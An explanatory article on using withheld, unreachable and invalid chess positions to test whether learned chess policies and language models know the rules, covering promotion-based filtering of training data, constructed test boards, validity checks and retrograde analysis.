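# Illegal and out-of-distribution chess positions as a test of whether a learned policy knows the rules

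## What is an illegal chess position, and what would it mean for a network to know the rules?

A neural network can learn to play chess from examples alone, without anyone programming in how the pieces move. It is trained on millions of positions, each paired with a move chosen by a strong player or program, until its own choices resemble those moves. Networks trained this way can play legal moves almost all the time. They may have learned how the pieces move, or the positions they encounter may just be so similar to those in their training data that the same moves are usually legal.

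In ordinary games both explanations predict the same behaviour, so researchers have turned to boards that rarely or never occur in ordinary games, such as those with three queens on one side, two bishops on squares of the same colour, fifteen knights, or a side with two kings or none. These boards are out-of-distribution, meaning that positions of this kind have zero or negligible probability in the training data. Many of them are legal, although people tend to call them all "illegal".

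### How the pieces move

Tournament chess follows the Laws of Chess of the International Chess Federation (FIDE). The current text has applied since January 2023 (FIDE, 2022), and a draft revision was still with a working group in August 2026 (FIDE, 2026). The board has eight columns, or files, lettered a to h, and eight rows, or ranks, numbered 1 to 8, so every square has a name such as e4. White and Black each begin with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns.

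A bishop moves any distance along a diagonal, a rook along a file or rank, and a queen along any of these. None of them can pass over another piece. A knight jumps two squares in one direction and one to the side. The king moves one square. A pawn moves one square straight ahead, or two on its first move, but it captures diagonally forward. No piece may land on a piece of its own colour, and landing on an enemy piece captures it.

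A pawn that reaches the far end of the board must immediately become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which is called promotion. Under the Laws, the player can choose any of these regardless of which pieces have been captured, so White can legally have three queens or two bishops on light squares. The only limit is the number of pawns. A side that promotes all eight can have nine queens or ten knights.

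Two other moves depend on what happened earlier in the game, so a picture of the board is not enough to tell whether either is available. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. Neither piece may have moved before, nothing may stand between them, and no enemy piece may attack the square the king starts on, crosses or lands on. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, as though that pawn had advanced only one.

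A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and no player may make a move that leaves or puts their own king in check. This rule can pin a piece to the line between its king and an attacker. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on e2, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between the knight and the rook are empty. The knight cannot move at all, because any jump would open the file and expose the king. A white rook on e2 could still move up the file, because it would keep shielding the king. Programmers call a move pseudo-legal if it follows the piece's way of moving, whether or not it leaves the king in check, so the knight's jumps are pseudo-legal but not legal. Knowing how knights jump is not enough for a network to get the pin right, because it also has to take account of the king and of a rook six squares away.

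### Writing down a position and a move

Most of the networks in this field read positions as text. The usual format is FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a single line with six fields, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* traces to a nineteenth-century system by the Scotsman David Forsyth and a computer standard by Steven Edwards. Here is a position after three moves by each side:

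`r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4`

The first field lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters are Black's (n is the knight, because k is the king), and digits count empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (w), the remaining castling rights (KQkq, kingside and queenside for both players), the en passant square (none here), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move.

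Moves have a shorter code. In the Universal Chess Interface, which Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed to connect chess programs to graphical boards, a move is written as its starting square followed by its destination. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives e2e4 for a pawn's double step, e1g1 for White castling on the king's side, and e7e8q for a pawn promoting to a queen. The code does not name the piece that moves, so f1b5 alone does not show whether the move is legal, which depends on what stands on f1 and on the squares in between.

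The position above comes from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to show what an error can reveal. White's bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If a network moves it to g1, it has probably failed to track that the piece is a bishop. If it moves the bishop to g2, it may have failed to track the white pawn there. The bishop went to b5 in the actual game, but c4 is also legal, so Toshniwal and colleagues scored legality separately from agreement with the move played.

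Their network read the list of moves so far, never a FEN line, and had to work out the position from those moves. This limits which tests are possible, because a list of legal moves can only lead to a position that a game can reach, while a FEN line can record any arrangement of pieces.

### Three kinds of test board

Article 3.10.3 of the Laws calls a position illegal when it "cannot have been reached by any series of legal moves". Whether a position is legal therefore doesn't depend on the moves the players actually made. Bill Smythe gives an example in the US Chess forum thread *Illegal Positions*. Black's knight makes an impossible leap from g8 to c5 and leaps back on the next turn, while White advances two centre pawns. The resulting position is legal despite the two illegal moves, because Black could have brought the knight out and back by legal ones.

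By this standard, the strange boards in the experiments fall into three kinds. Small changes to one board can produce all three. In each, White is to move and there are no castling rights.

| Kind of board | Example | Can a game reach it? | Do the rules settle which moves are legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | `6k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/QQQ4K` | Yes, after two promotions | Yes |
| Unreachable | `6k1/8/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/QQQ4K` | No | Yes |
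| Invalid | `6k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/QQQ3KK` | No | Only with an extra convention |

The top board is a legal chess position. It counts as withheld only if the experimenters deliberately removed boards like it from the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* before training a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to play. Without that filtering, the same board would be a rare but ordinary example. A test on withheld positions checks whether a network can handle legal positions of a kind it has never seen. The correct answers are beyond dispute, so a network that gets them wrong is failing at chess.

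A position in which White has three queens and all eight pawns is illegal because no legal game can reach it, since two of the queens must once have been pawns. The queens still move as usual. FIDE defines a legal move as one that meets Articles 3.1 to 3.9, and apart from castling and the pawn's special moves, those articles deal only with where the pieces stand now. A legal move therefore has an exact meaning even in an illegal position. This lets experimenters use positions much further from the training data, including boards with fifteen or more knights, and still mark every answer right or wrong. Such tests show whether a network applies the rules when nothing else about the board is plausible.

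When White has two kings, moves can't always be marked legal or illegal. If the kings are on g1 and h1, a black rook on h8 attacks the one on h1 but not the one on g1. The Laws forbid leaving "the king" in check but don't cover a second king, so they don't settle whether White must respond. White has more legal moves if only one king must be safe than if both must be. Horde, a chess variant that Mészáros and colleagues also used, gives White 36 pawns and no king, so it needs its own rule for how Black wins, which is by capturing all of White's pieces.

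An invalid position can also look normal. If the black king in the top board stood on h8 instead of g8, the queen on a1 would attack it along the long diagonal on White's turn. White could then take the king, which FIDE forbids. No legal game reaches this position, because Black would have had to deal with the check first. On invalid boards, a legality score measures agreement with whatever convention the experimenter picked, so it is often more sensible to test whether a model detects that something is wrong.

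Unreachable and invalid positions are both illegal positions in FIDE's sense. Withheld positions are not.

### What a learned policy learns from

A learned policy is a network that takes a position or a move history and outputs a probability for each possible move. The Universal Chess Interface format has 1,968 codes for these moves, covering every move a queen or knight could make between two squares, plus the promotions. Mészáros and colleagues estimate that about 30 are legal in a typical position, so a policy that guessed at random would choose a legal move about 1.5% of the time. They let the network choose from the whole list. If a programmer removed the illegal codes first, every answer would be legal and the test would be worthless.

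The commonest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning, which is imitation of an expert. The training set consists of pairs, a position s and the expert's move a. For the data that Mészáros and colleagues used, the expert was Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches ahead. It spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in a position, and the move with the highest score became the label. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible over all N pairs:

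L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Here π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability the network assigns to the expert's move a_i in position s_i. The loss for a pair is 0 if that probability is 1 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The formula doesn't include legality. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of the expert's move lowers the probabilities of the other 1,967, whether they are good legal moves or illegal ones, such as a bishop moving through pawns. The training set provides only indirect evidence of the rules, because the right answer is always a legal move.

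The formula also doesn't favor one way of finding the expert's move over another. Two policies that give identical probabilities on every kind of board in the training data have the same loss, even if they differ on all other boards, and they will score the same on any test drawn from the same games. One might apply the rules while the other relies on a shortcut that fails only on kinds of boards missing from the training data. For instance, if no training board has two white bishops on light squares, a network could use a single internal slot for "White's light-squared bishop" and move whatever the slot contains. This would work on every training board but fail on a board with two such bishops.

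The transformer trained by Mészáros and colleagues chose a legal move on all 2,000 familiar test boards, half of them puzzles and half positions from ordinary games. This puts its true rate of illegal moves on such boards below roughly 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The single-slot network and the rule-following one explain this result equally well.

Testing on new games does not solve this problem. Toshniwal and colleagues made sure that none of their test openings, each between 51 and 100 moves long, occurred in the training data, so a network could not succeed by looking up a stored game and copying the next move. But a new middlegame still has the usual number of pieces in the usual sorts of places, and a network that had learned only the usual patterns would probably handle it. To separate the two policies, a test needs a board that lacks something all the training boards shared.

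### Three meanings of "knowing the rules"

A network that does well on such boards may have "internalised the rules" in any of three senses, and it can satisfy one without the others.

In the weakest sense, a network knows the rules if it chooses a legal move on any board where legal moves are defined. The legal-move rate measures this as the share of many unfamiliar boards on which the policy's most probable move is legal. This is a lenient test, because the policy needs to find only one of perhaps thirty legal moves, and it can find a safe king move while misjudging everything else on the board.

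A stricter sense of knowing the rules requires the policy to give probability only to legal moves. Imagine a policy that puts 60% on a legal rook move and spreads 40% over moves that jump the rook across other pieces. Its top choice is legal, so it passes the modest test, but a move drawn at random from its probabilities would be illegal 40% of the time. The stricter test measures the legal probability mass, which is the total probability on all the legal moves. This can come very close to 1 but not reach it, because the standard final step of these networks gives every move on the list some probability. Toshniwal and colleagues used a related check based on ranking. If a piece has five legal destinations, the check counts how many of them are among the five squares the network ranks highest. The two checks can give different results. For example, a policy trained to copy the best move may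 be almost certain of it and rank the remaining moves, legal and illegal, in no particular order.

The last sense of knowing the rules is recognising which positions can occur in a game. An ordinary program that lists legal moves will handle a position where one side has fifteen knights correctly, but it does not detect that no game can produce that position. A few lines of code that count knights would reject it, even though they could not generate a single move. In principle, the rules of movement determine which positions can occur, since FIDE defines an illegal position as one that no series of legal moves can reach. Applying that definition, however, means reasoning backwards over every game that might have led to the position.

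Counting pieces catches only the most obvious illegal positions. If White's king and queen are swapped on the starting board, every count is correct, but the position is illegal because neither piece could have got out from behind its own pawns to change places. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can only output a move, so it cannot report that a position is illegal, and the fact that it keeps playing is not evidence that it represents the position as possible. Testing for recognition requires a model that can answer a question about the position or decline to evaluate it. The test must also mix legal positions with illegal ones, so that a model that refuses everything does not get full marks.

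## How are promotion-based positions kept out of training and used as a test?

Mészáros and colleagues kept boards with extra pieces, such as a second queen or a third knight, out of training and used them for testing. A side can get these extra pieces only by promoting a pawn.

### From ChessBench to the filtered training set

They started from ChessBench, a public collection of chess positions from Google DeepMind, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). To build it, Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games played on the free chess server Lichess in February 2023, took every board from every game, and removed duplicates. They then used Stockfish 16 to label each remaining board with its highest-scoring move, choosing arbitrarily between ties. They dropped some boards because Stockfish timed out, which left 527,633,465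 pairs of a board and a best move.

Discarding duplicates changes the mix of boards. The starting position occurs in all 10 million games but only once in ChessBench, and repeated positions from popular openings are reduced in the same way. Boards from late in a game rarely repeat, so they make up a larger share of ChessBench than of the original games. Since a pawn needs at least five moves to promote, boards with surplus pieces tend to occur late, so their share probably rises too.

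Mészáros and colleagues removed every board on which a side had more pieces of any type than it starts the game with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Their example is a board with three white queens, but the rule as written also excludes boards with two. They trained on the remaining 525,388,668 boards.

The paper reports removing about 2.5 million boards, or 0.43% of the total, but 2.5 million would be 0.47%. Subtracting the filtered total from the ChessBench total gives 2,244,797 boards, or 0.43%, so the percentage is right and 2.5 million seems to be a loose rounding.

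Training ran for 10 million steps with 256 boards in each. Without the filter, 0.43% of those boards would have had surplus pieces, so the network would have trained on such boards about 11 million times and they would not have been unfamiliar.

### Counting the promotions behind a board

The filter can count the promotions that must have occurred to produce a given board. Each side starts with one queen, two rooks, two knights, one light-squared bishop and one dark-squared bishop. Captures can only lower these numbers, and only promotion can raise them. So if White has Q queens, at least Q − 1 of them were once pawns. The same reasoning applies to rooks and knights beyond two.

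Bishops need two separate counts because a bishop never leaves the colour it stands on. Two bishops on light squares prove that a pawn promoted, even though two is the normal total. With R for rooks and N for knights, the count for one side is:

E = max(0, Q − 1) + max(0, R − 2) + max(0, N − 2) + max(0, light-squared bishops − 1) + max(0, dark-squared bishops − 1)

No term can fall below zero, because a missing piece of one type doesn't cancel a surplus of another. For example, a side with no queen and three knights has promoted at least once, but if the terms could go negative, the missing queen would cancel the extra knight.

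E is the smallest number of promotions that could explain a side's pieces. A board should be withheld from training if E is above 0 for either side. This condition covers both parts of the rule that Mészáros and colleagues used, since a side with three bishops must have at least two on squares of the same colour.

A side with P pawns left has lost 8 − P to promotion or capture, so it can have promoted at most 8 − P times. If E is greater than 8 − P, no game can reach the position.

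Suppose White has three queens, six pawns and a king, and Black has only a king:

`6k1/8/8/8/8/8/PPPPPP2/QQQ4K`

Here E is 2, and 8 − 6 is also 2, so the missing pawns from g2 and h2 can account for both extra queens. A game can reach this position because White can capture the black pawns on those two files and then promote its own. If we add a seventh white pawn on g2, E is still 2 but 8 − 7 is only 1. One pawn can't have become two queens, so the position is unreachable.

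A board can pass this check and still be unreachable. In the next example, White has a second queen on a3 and no pawn on a2, and everything else is on its starting square:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/Q7/1PPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR`

White has two queens and seven pawns, so E and 8 − 7 are both 1. But neither player has captured anything, because all 32 pieces are still on the board. A pawn changes files only by capturing, so White's missing pawn would have had to go straight up the a-file, through the black pawn that has never left a7. The count doesn't detect this because it covers one side at a time and ignores where the pieces stand.

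Proving that a position is reachable requires a sequence of legal moves that leads to it. Every ChessBench board comes from a game that provides such a sequence, so none of the boards that the filter removed is illegal. The limit of 8 − P is useful only when researchers build boards from scratch.

### The three sets of withheld boards

Mészáros and colleagues made three test sets of 1,000 boards each, all with surplus pieces. More pieces contains boards with too many pieces of one type, and Same color contains boards with two bishops on squares of one colour. A board with three bishops fits both descriptions, and they don't say which set it would go into. According to their paper, both sets came from ChessBench's test split, which Ruoss and colleagues had prepared from 1,000 games played in March 2023, in the same way as the training data.

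Their third set, OOD (out-of-distribution) Puzzles, consists of Lichess puzzles with either kind of surplus. A puzzle is a position from a game and a sequence of moves that solves it. At each turn, any other move would leave the player considerably worse off, except that every checkmate counts as correct. The puzzles can therefore test whether the network plays well on withheld boards, as well as legally. Their solutions average 3.36 moves, compared with 3.69 for the 1,000 ordinary puzzles that Mészáros and colleagues also used.

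Papers differ on what counts as out-of-distribution. Ruoss and colleagues applied the term to Lichess puzzles in general, presumably because puzzles differ from typical game positions. Mészáros and colleagues treat puzzles with the usual pieces as in-distribution and only those with surplus pieces as out-of-distribution.

The test split, the stated source of More pieces and Same color, seems too small to have supplied their 2,000 boards. It has only 62,561 pairs of a board and a best move. If 0.43% of those boards had surplus pieces, as in the training data, only about 270 would qualify. Perhaps some of the 2,000 came from the 2.2 million boards that the filter removed from the training data. That would not invalidate the test, since the network never trained on those boards either.

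If all 2,000 did come from the same 1,000 games, however, many would be successive positions from the same game, with only a piece or two moved. A network that handles one of these boards will probably handle the next, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 boards from separate games.

The sets also differ in how much freedom the player to move has. Mészáros and colleagues asked Stockfish for its best three, five and ten moves on each board and recorded how many boards had that many legal moves. Subtracting from 1,000 gives the number of boards with fewer:

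| Set (1,000 boards each) | Stated source | Fewer than 3 legal moves | Fewer than 10 legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test boards | ChessBench test split | 35 | 114 |
| More pieces | ChessBench test split | 181 | 457 |
| Same color | ChessBench test split | 226 | 455 |
| Ordinary puzzles | Lichess puzzles | 10 | 102 |
| OOD Puzzles | Lichess puzzles | 19 | 53 |

A player with two or three queens normally has dozens of legal moves. A player with fewer than ten is usually in check or has almost nothing left but a king. So on many of the More pieces boards, the surplus pieces probably belong to the opponent. This can happen because the filter removes a board whichever side has the surplus. On those boards, the network has to keep its own king off the squares that the opponent's queens attack, which tests a different part of the rules from moving a third queen.

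The Same color boards probably look similar. Players almost never have a practical reason to promote a pawn to a bishop instead of a queen, so many of these boards may come from games that one side had already won and was finishing for fun. In the OOD Puzzles, by contrast, the player to move nearly always has at least ten moves to choose from.

The withheld boards in More pieces have surplus pieces, and they give the player whose turn it is far fewer legal moves than the ordinary test boards do. If a network makes more illegal moves on the withheld boards, either difference could be responsible. Testing ordinary boards with equally few legal moves would help separate the two effects, but Mészáros and colleagues don't report such a test.

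### What the filter leaves in

Mészáros and colleagues write that they treat positions reachable by promotion as out-of-distribution, but their filter removes only some of them. Suppose the players exchange queens, and White later promotes a pawn to a new queen. White now has one queen, so E is 0 and the board stays in the training data. FEN doesn't mark promoted pieces, so a program that reads only the board can't tell that this queen used to be a pawn.

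Sometimes a board proves that a pawn promoted even though every piece count is normal. If White's pawns are still on b2 and d2, the bishop that started on c1 could never have left that square. A white bishop on g5, a dark square, must then be a promoted pawn. If White has no other dark-squared bishop, E is 0 and the filter keeps the position.

Neither gap weakens the test much, because a promoted queen or bishop moves exactly like an original one. But the network did train on boards with promoted pieces, just never on boards with a surplus of them.

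Promotion moves also remain in the data as labels, because the filter checks only the board before the move. If White has a queen on d1 and a pawn on e7, and Stockfish's best move is e7e8q, that board and move stay in the data. The next board, which has two white queens, is removed. The network therefore learns to make moves that lead to kinds of positions it has never seen. When Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, 0.29% of the boards on which it had to move in standard chess had surplus pieces.

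These labels also contain a little information about the withheld boards. Stockfish chose e7e8q after searching ahead through positions with a second queen, so the label reflects how good those positions are. The network can learn from it that a second queen is worth having, but the label isn't an example of a legal move on a board that has one.

### What zero probability guarantees

After filtering, the training data contains no boards with E above 0, so the network can't have memorized such a board or had its mistakes on one corrected during training. This rules out exact copies of any board in More pieces or Same color. Ordinary test sets can share boards with the training data. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the boards in their test split also occurred in their largest training set, mostly boards from very early in the game. They kept these boards to avoid distorting the mix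 of positions.

The abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, apparently a later version of the same study, describes the test boards as "never seen during training". That is true of whole boards, but parts of them can appear often in the training data.

The way the network reads a board makes this concrete. Its input is a FEN line with a dot for every empty square in place of the usual digits, so the line always has 77 characters, and 64 of them correspond to fixed squares. On a board with white queens on a1, b1 and c1, the characters for those three squares are all Q. The training data contains boards with a white queen on a1, others with one on b1 and others with one on c1. It just never has two of these on the same board. If P is the probability in the training data and x with a subscript is what stands on that square:

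P(x_a1 = Q) > 0 and P(x_b1 = Q) > 0, but P(x_a1 = Q and x_b1 = Q) = 0

How new a board is also depends on which piece is extra. A board is new if a side has two queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The training data has many boards where a side has two knights or two rooks, in all sorts of places, so only a third is new. A board with three knights is therefore closer to the training data than one with two queens. More pieces combines both kinds of board in one set, and Mészáros and colleagues don't break down their results by type of piece.

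The Same color boards should cause errors in a network with a single slot for "White's light-squared bishop". A network that handles each piece separately should avoid these errors, because it would check what stands on a square and whether the path to another square is clear, and it could do this for three queens as easily as for one.

But a network could also pass by learning a separate pattern for every square. It might learn that a queen on a1 can go to a3 if a2 is empty and none of its own pieces is on a3, and separately learn the equivalent pattern for a queen on b1. Such a network would have no general rule for queens, yet it could combine its patterns correctly on a board with three queens. To rule this out, researchers could remove every board with a white queen on a1 from the training data and then test the network on those boards. The training data would still include moves such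 as a1a8 and a1h8 by White's rooks and bishops, but the network would have to generalize from queens on other squares to predict that a white queen on a1 can make both.

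## How are positions built that no game could reach?

Filtering boards from real games never yields an illegal position, so researchers who want one have to place the pieces themselves. They can easily end up with a different kind of board from the one they intended.

### Boards crowded with knights

Mészáros and colleagues built the Knights&Rooks set to probe the limits of their network. Each of its 1,000 boards has only a king for Black, and a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights for White. The pieces are placed at random, with White to move. The fullest boards have 20 white pieces, four more than White starts a game with.

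They included the rooks to restrict the black king, and they made sure that the black king was never in check. Without this condition, White could sometimes have captured the king, which would make the position invalid. The condition also keeps the two kings off neighbouring squares, if the program counts a king as an attacker. Every board therefore has well-defined legal moves, and Stockfish found at least ten on each of the 1,000.

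Because White faces only a lone king, White is never in check and none of its pieces is ever pinned. Every pseudo-legal move is legal except king moves to squares beside the black king, so the set hardly tests the rule against exposing one's own king. It tests whether a network has learned how knights and rooks move on a crowded board, where the most likely mistakes are landing on a friendly piece or moving a rook through one.

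White has no pawns left on these boards, so up to eight may have promoted. For R rooks and N knights, the promotion count E from the previous section is (R − 2) + (N − 2), and a board is illegal if E is more than 8, because no game could produce it.

| White rooks | Numbers of knights that the count allows | Numbers of knights that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 10 | 11 to 15 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 10 to 15 |
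| 4 | 3 to 8 | 9 to 15 |

That makes 39 combinations, of which the count allows 21 and rules out 18. Mészáros and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 boards have each combination. If all were equally common, about 460 boards would be unreachable and most of the other 540 would be strange but legal. The network trained on neither kind, because the training filter removes any board with three or more knights.

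A single legal-move rate for Knights&Rooks therefore can't show whether unreachability affects the network. Splitting the results along the line in the table would help, although boards on the unreachable side also have more knights on average. The fairest comparison is between boards just either side of the line, such as those with two rooks and ten knights and those with two rooks and eleven. They are almost equally crowded, but only the boards with eleven knights are certain to be unreachable.

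### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, or Fischer Random, is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on White's first rank before the game begins. Black's pieces mirror White's, and the pawns start in their usual places. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks so that it can castle on either side.

The name comes from the number of possible starts. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, which leaves six squares for the queen. The two knights can then go on the remaining five squares in 10 ways, and the last three squares must hold a rook, the king and a rook, in that order:

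4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on all of these except the standard start. For another set, called "All starting positions", they dropped the conditions on the bishops and the king, which raises the number of arrangements to 8! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 5,040. They sampled 1,000 boards from the arrangements that a standard game cannot reach.

Nearly all shuffled starts are unreachable. While all eight pawns stand on the second rank, the bishops, queen and king behind them can't move. Only the knights can jump over the pawns. Once a knight has left, the rook beside it can step onto the empty square, and the knight can return to the corner through b3 or g3. So a standard game can swap the rook and knight on one or both sides, but it can't otherwise rearrange the back rank.

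This gives three reachable arrangements besides the standard one. All three are in the Chess960 set, and a standard game could produce them as long as the castling field gives no rights to a rook that has moved. The other 956 Chess960 arrangements are unreachable. These 956 are among the 5,036 unreachable arrangements, so if the sampling was even, about 190 of the 1,000 boards in All starting positions are Chess960 starts.

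These boards look nothing like the training data, but finding a legal move on them is easy. According to the paper's appendix, a shuffled start has at most 20 legal moves, 16 by pawns and four by knights. A knight in a corner has only one move, so the number can fall to 18. All 16 pawn moves are legal whatever stands behind the pawns. A policy that ignored the first rank and always played d2d4 would make a legal move on every board in both sets. A network makes an illegal move only if it plays something like g1f3 when the piece on g1 is not a knight.

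The limit of 20 moves doesn't count castling. In Chess960, castling to the right puts the king on g1 and the rook on f1, wherever they started. If the king starts on f1 and the rook on g1, they can exchange places on the first move. By the same kind of counting as above, 162 of the 960 starting positions allow castling on the first move, on one side or the other. The python-chess software library, which generates legal moves and checks positions, writes castling in Chess960 as a king move onto the rook's square, according to its main reference page, *Core*. With the king on f1 and the rook on g1, the code f1g1 is therefore legal under Chess960 rules but illegal under standard rules, because the king would land on its own rook.

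Mészáros and colleagues don't state which castling rights their shuffled boards carried, and either choice adds something unfamiliar. Full castling rights with the king away from e1 never occur in standard chess. If the castling field is blank, the position has a full set of pieces behind unmoved pawns but no right to castle, which must be very rare.

### Boards that break a rule on purpose

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, needed illegal positions for a different purpose. They asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and to decline when a position was illegal. Their program placed pieces according to six patterns, each with a label for the fault it was meant to contain:

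| What the program placed | Intended fault | Kind of board, if that is the only fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two white kings | Too many kings | Invalid |
| No black king | Missing king | Invalid |
| A white pawn on the first rank | Pawn where no pawn can stand | Unreachable, with some doubt about the pawn's moves |
| Pawns filling ranks 2 to 7 | More than eight pawns per side | Unreachable |
| Two kings and two rooks on random squares | Both kings in check | Invalid |
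| One pawn of each colour on its starting rank | Impossible en passant square | Invalid |

The Laws allow a pawn to advance two squares on its first move. This rule is written for pawns that start on the second rank, so it is unclear how a pawn on the first rank, such as the one on g1, may move.

The program filled in the rest of the FEN line at random, including the side to move, the castling rights and the two counters, and it added an en passant square to about 30% of the positions. This causes trouble because those fields have to agree with the board. For example, White can have the right to castle kingside only if the king is on e1 and a rook is on h1. On a board with few pieces in random places, almost any castling right is wrong.

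Hu and colleagues generated 5,000 of these boards and gave the models the first 500. They checked those 500 with python-chess, and all were invalid, 369 of them for more than one reason. If a model rejects a board with two white kings and impossible castling rights, the rejection doesn't show which fault it detected.

The last two patterns had a worse problem, because many of their boards lacked the flaw they were labelled with. Of the 81 boards labelled as having both kings in check, only 25 had the side not to move in check, which is what makes such a board invalid. Randomly placed rooks often attack neither king. Of the 67 boards labelled as having an impossible en passant square, only 33 had one. The other 34 presumably had no en passant square at all, since any such square would be impossible with both pawns still on their starting ranks.

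The remaining 90 boards didn't have the labelled fault. On 88 of them, the castling rights or en passant square didn't fit the pieces, and seven had no king, so a few had both faults. The kings may be missing because the program sometimes put a rook on a square that already held a king.

The overall share of boards that each model rejected is still usable, because rejecting was correct every time. A breakdown by pattern would be misleading, because most of the "both kings in check" boards don't test whether a model can detect a check. Many are probably ordinary endgame positions with the wrong letters in the castling field, and erasing those letters would make them legal. Evaluating such a board is a much smaller mistake than evaluating one with two white kings.

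### What a validity check catches

Hu and colleagues used version 1.11.2 of python-chess. Fiekas (2025), in *chess 1.11.2*, dates its release to February 2025, and the code in python-chess' *Source code for chess* appears to match it. That code looks for these faults:

- an empty board, a missing king, or more than two kings in total
- more than 16 pieces or more than eight pawns on one side
- a pawn on the first or eighth rank
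- castling rights without the king and rook on their original squares
- an en passant square on the wrong rank, or without an enemy pawn that could just have advanced past it
- a check against the player who is not to move
- a check that no single move could have produced

The code's limits on material are loose. It accepts the unreachable board from the first section, on which White has a king, three queens and all eight pawns, because White has only twelve pieces. Of the 18 impossible combinations on the Knights&Rooks boards, it rejects only the nine with more than 16 white pieces. For instance, it accepts two rooks and thirteen knights, which would take eleven promotions.

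Limiting each type of piece separately works better but leaves gaps. *Check all piece counts in 'ChessBoard::is_valid'*, a code change to a small chess program, allows at most nine queens and ten each of rooks, bishops and knights. These limits would reject 15 of the 18 combinations. They would accept four rooks with ten knights, because each number is possible alone, even though the two together need ten promotions. They would also accept the three queens and eight pawns.

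The newer python-chess documentation describes an added flag for material that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The flag treats light-squared and dark-squared bishops separately, as the promotion count does. By that description, it should reject the three queens with eight pawns and all 18 impossible combinations. Whether a board counts as valid in python-chess depends on the version, so a study should report which one it used. Experimenters with an older version can calculate E and compare it with the number of missing pawns.

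Even the newer check counts material without considering where the pieces stand. According to the documentation, a position can pass without being reachable. For example, all Chess960 starting positions pass once their castling fields are blank. A shuffled starting position with both of White's bishops on the same colour should fail, because one of them must be a promoted pawn, yet all eight pawns are still on the board.

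A chess engine can't replace such a check. When Hu and colleagues gave Stockfish a board with a white pawn on g1, it scored the position as 511 centipawns in White's favor, or just over five pawns. Some illegal positions cause worse problems. In the changelog, the python-chess developers cited certain positions that "break Stockfish" as a reason for adding a test for impossible checks. A program that uses Stockfish to rate moves on artificial boards should therefore check the boards first.

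### Reasoning backwards from the board

The positions that caused trouble for Stockfish have two long-range pieces attacking the king along the same line. Suppose White's king on e1 is in check from black rooks on a1 and h1, and the rook on a1 moved last. Before that move, something must have blocked the rook on h1, or White would already have been in check and would have had to respond. Only the moving rook could have been blocking it, from f1 or g1. But a rook can't get from either square to a1 in one move, because the white king is in the way. The same argument applies if the rook on h1 moved last.

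This is reasoning backwards from a position to the moves that might have led to it, which composers of chess problems call retrograde analysis. It can expose illegal positions that look perfectly normal to a program that counts pieces. This one satisfies every condition of Knights&Rooks:

`6Nk/6NN/8/8/8/8/8/KRR5`

In one unreachable position, White is to move and has two rooks and three knights, which takes only one promotion. Black has only a king, which is on h8 and not in check. Black's last move must have brought the king there from g8, g7 or h7, but white knights occupy all three squares, so no such move was possible. If it were Black's turn, this problem would disappear, because a white knight could have just moved from g5 to h7.

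With more knights, a king can be trapped in this way without a knight on every neighbouring square. Two knights can't give check at once, because only one piece moves at a time and moving another piece can't uncover a knight's attack. So the king can't have come from any square that two knights attack. The newer python-chess test applies this rule to checks on the current board, but not to the squares the king could have come from on the previous move. Some of the Knights&Rooks boards with eight or ten knights could be unreachable for this reason, even though the promotion count allows them.

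These cases are easy because the contradiction appears after one step. Usually there are many possible last moves, and any of them may have been a capture. Since the board doesn't show what a piece captured, each possible capture leads back to several earlier positions with different pieces restored. One legal game is enough to prove that a position is reachable, but an analyst has to rule out all of these routes to prove that it isn't.

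Boards with a short proof that they are reachable or unreachable are safer for experiments. A board is certainly unreachable if it would require too many promotions, if its pawns could never have let the other pieces out, or if no legal last move could have produced it. Boards that pass all these tests but don't come from a game belong in a separate group, because nobody has shown whether they are reachable.

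### Building boards in pairs

A network may do badly on an illegal position for reasons unrelated to legality. The board may be crowded, the player may be in check, or there may be very few legal moves. The best protection is to edit one feature of a board and test the network on both versions.

Hu and colleagues did something similar with legal-looking boards. They played random moves from the starting position, removed every pawn, and discarded any board that failed the python-chess check. They then rotated each board by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 went to h8. Without pawns or castling rights, rotation doesn't affect how the game should go. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated boards but also 355 of the unrotated ones, so rotation probably doesn't explain all 1,367 refusals.

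The position with the trapped king has a good twin:

| Board, White to move | Can a game reach it? | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| `6Nk/6NN/8/8/8/8/8/KRR5` | No | 31 |
| `6Nk/N5N1/8/8/8/8/8/KRR5` | Yes | 31 |

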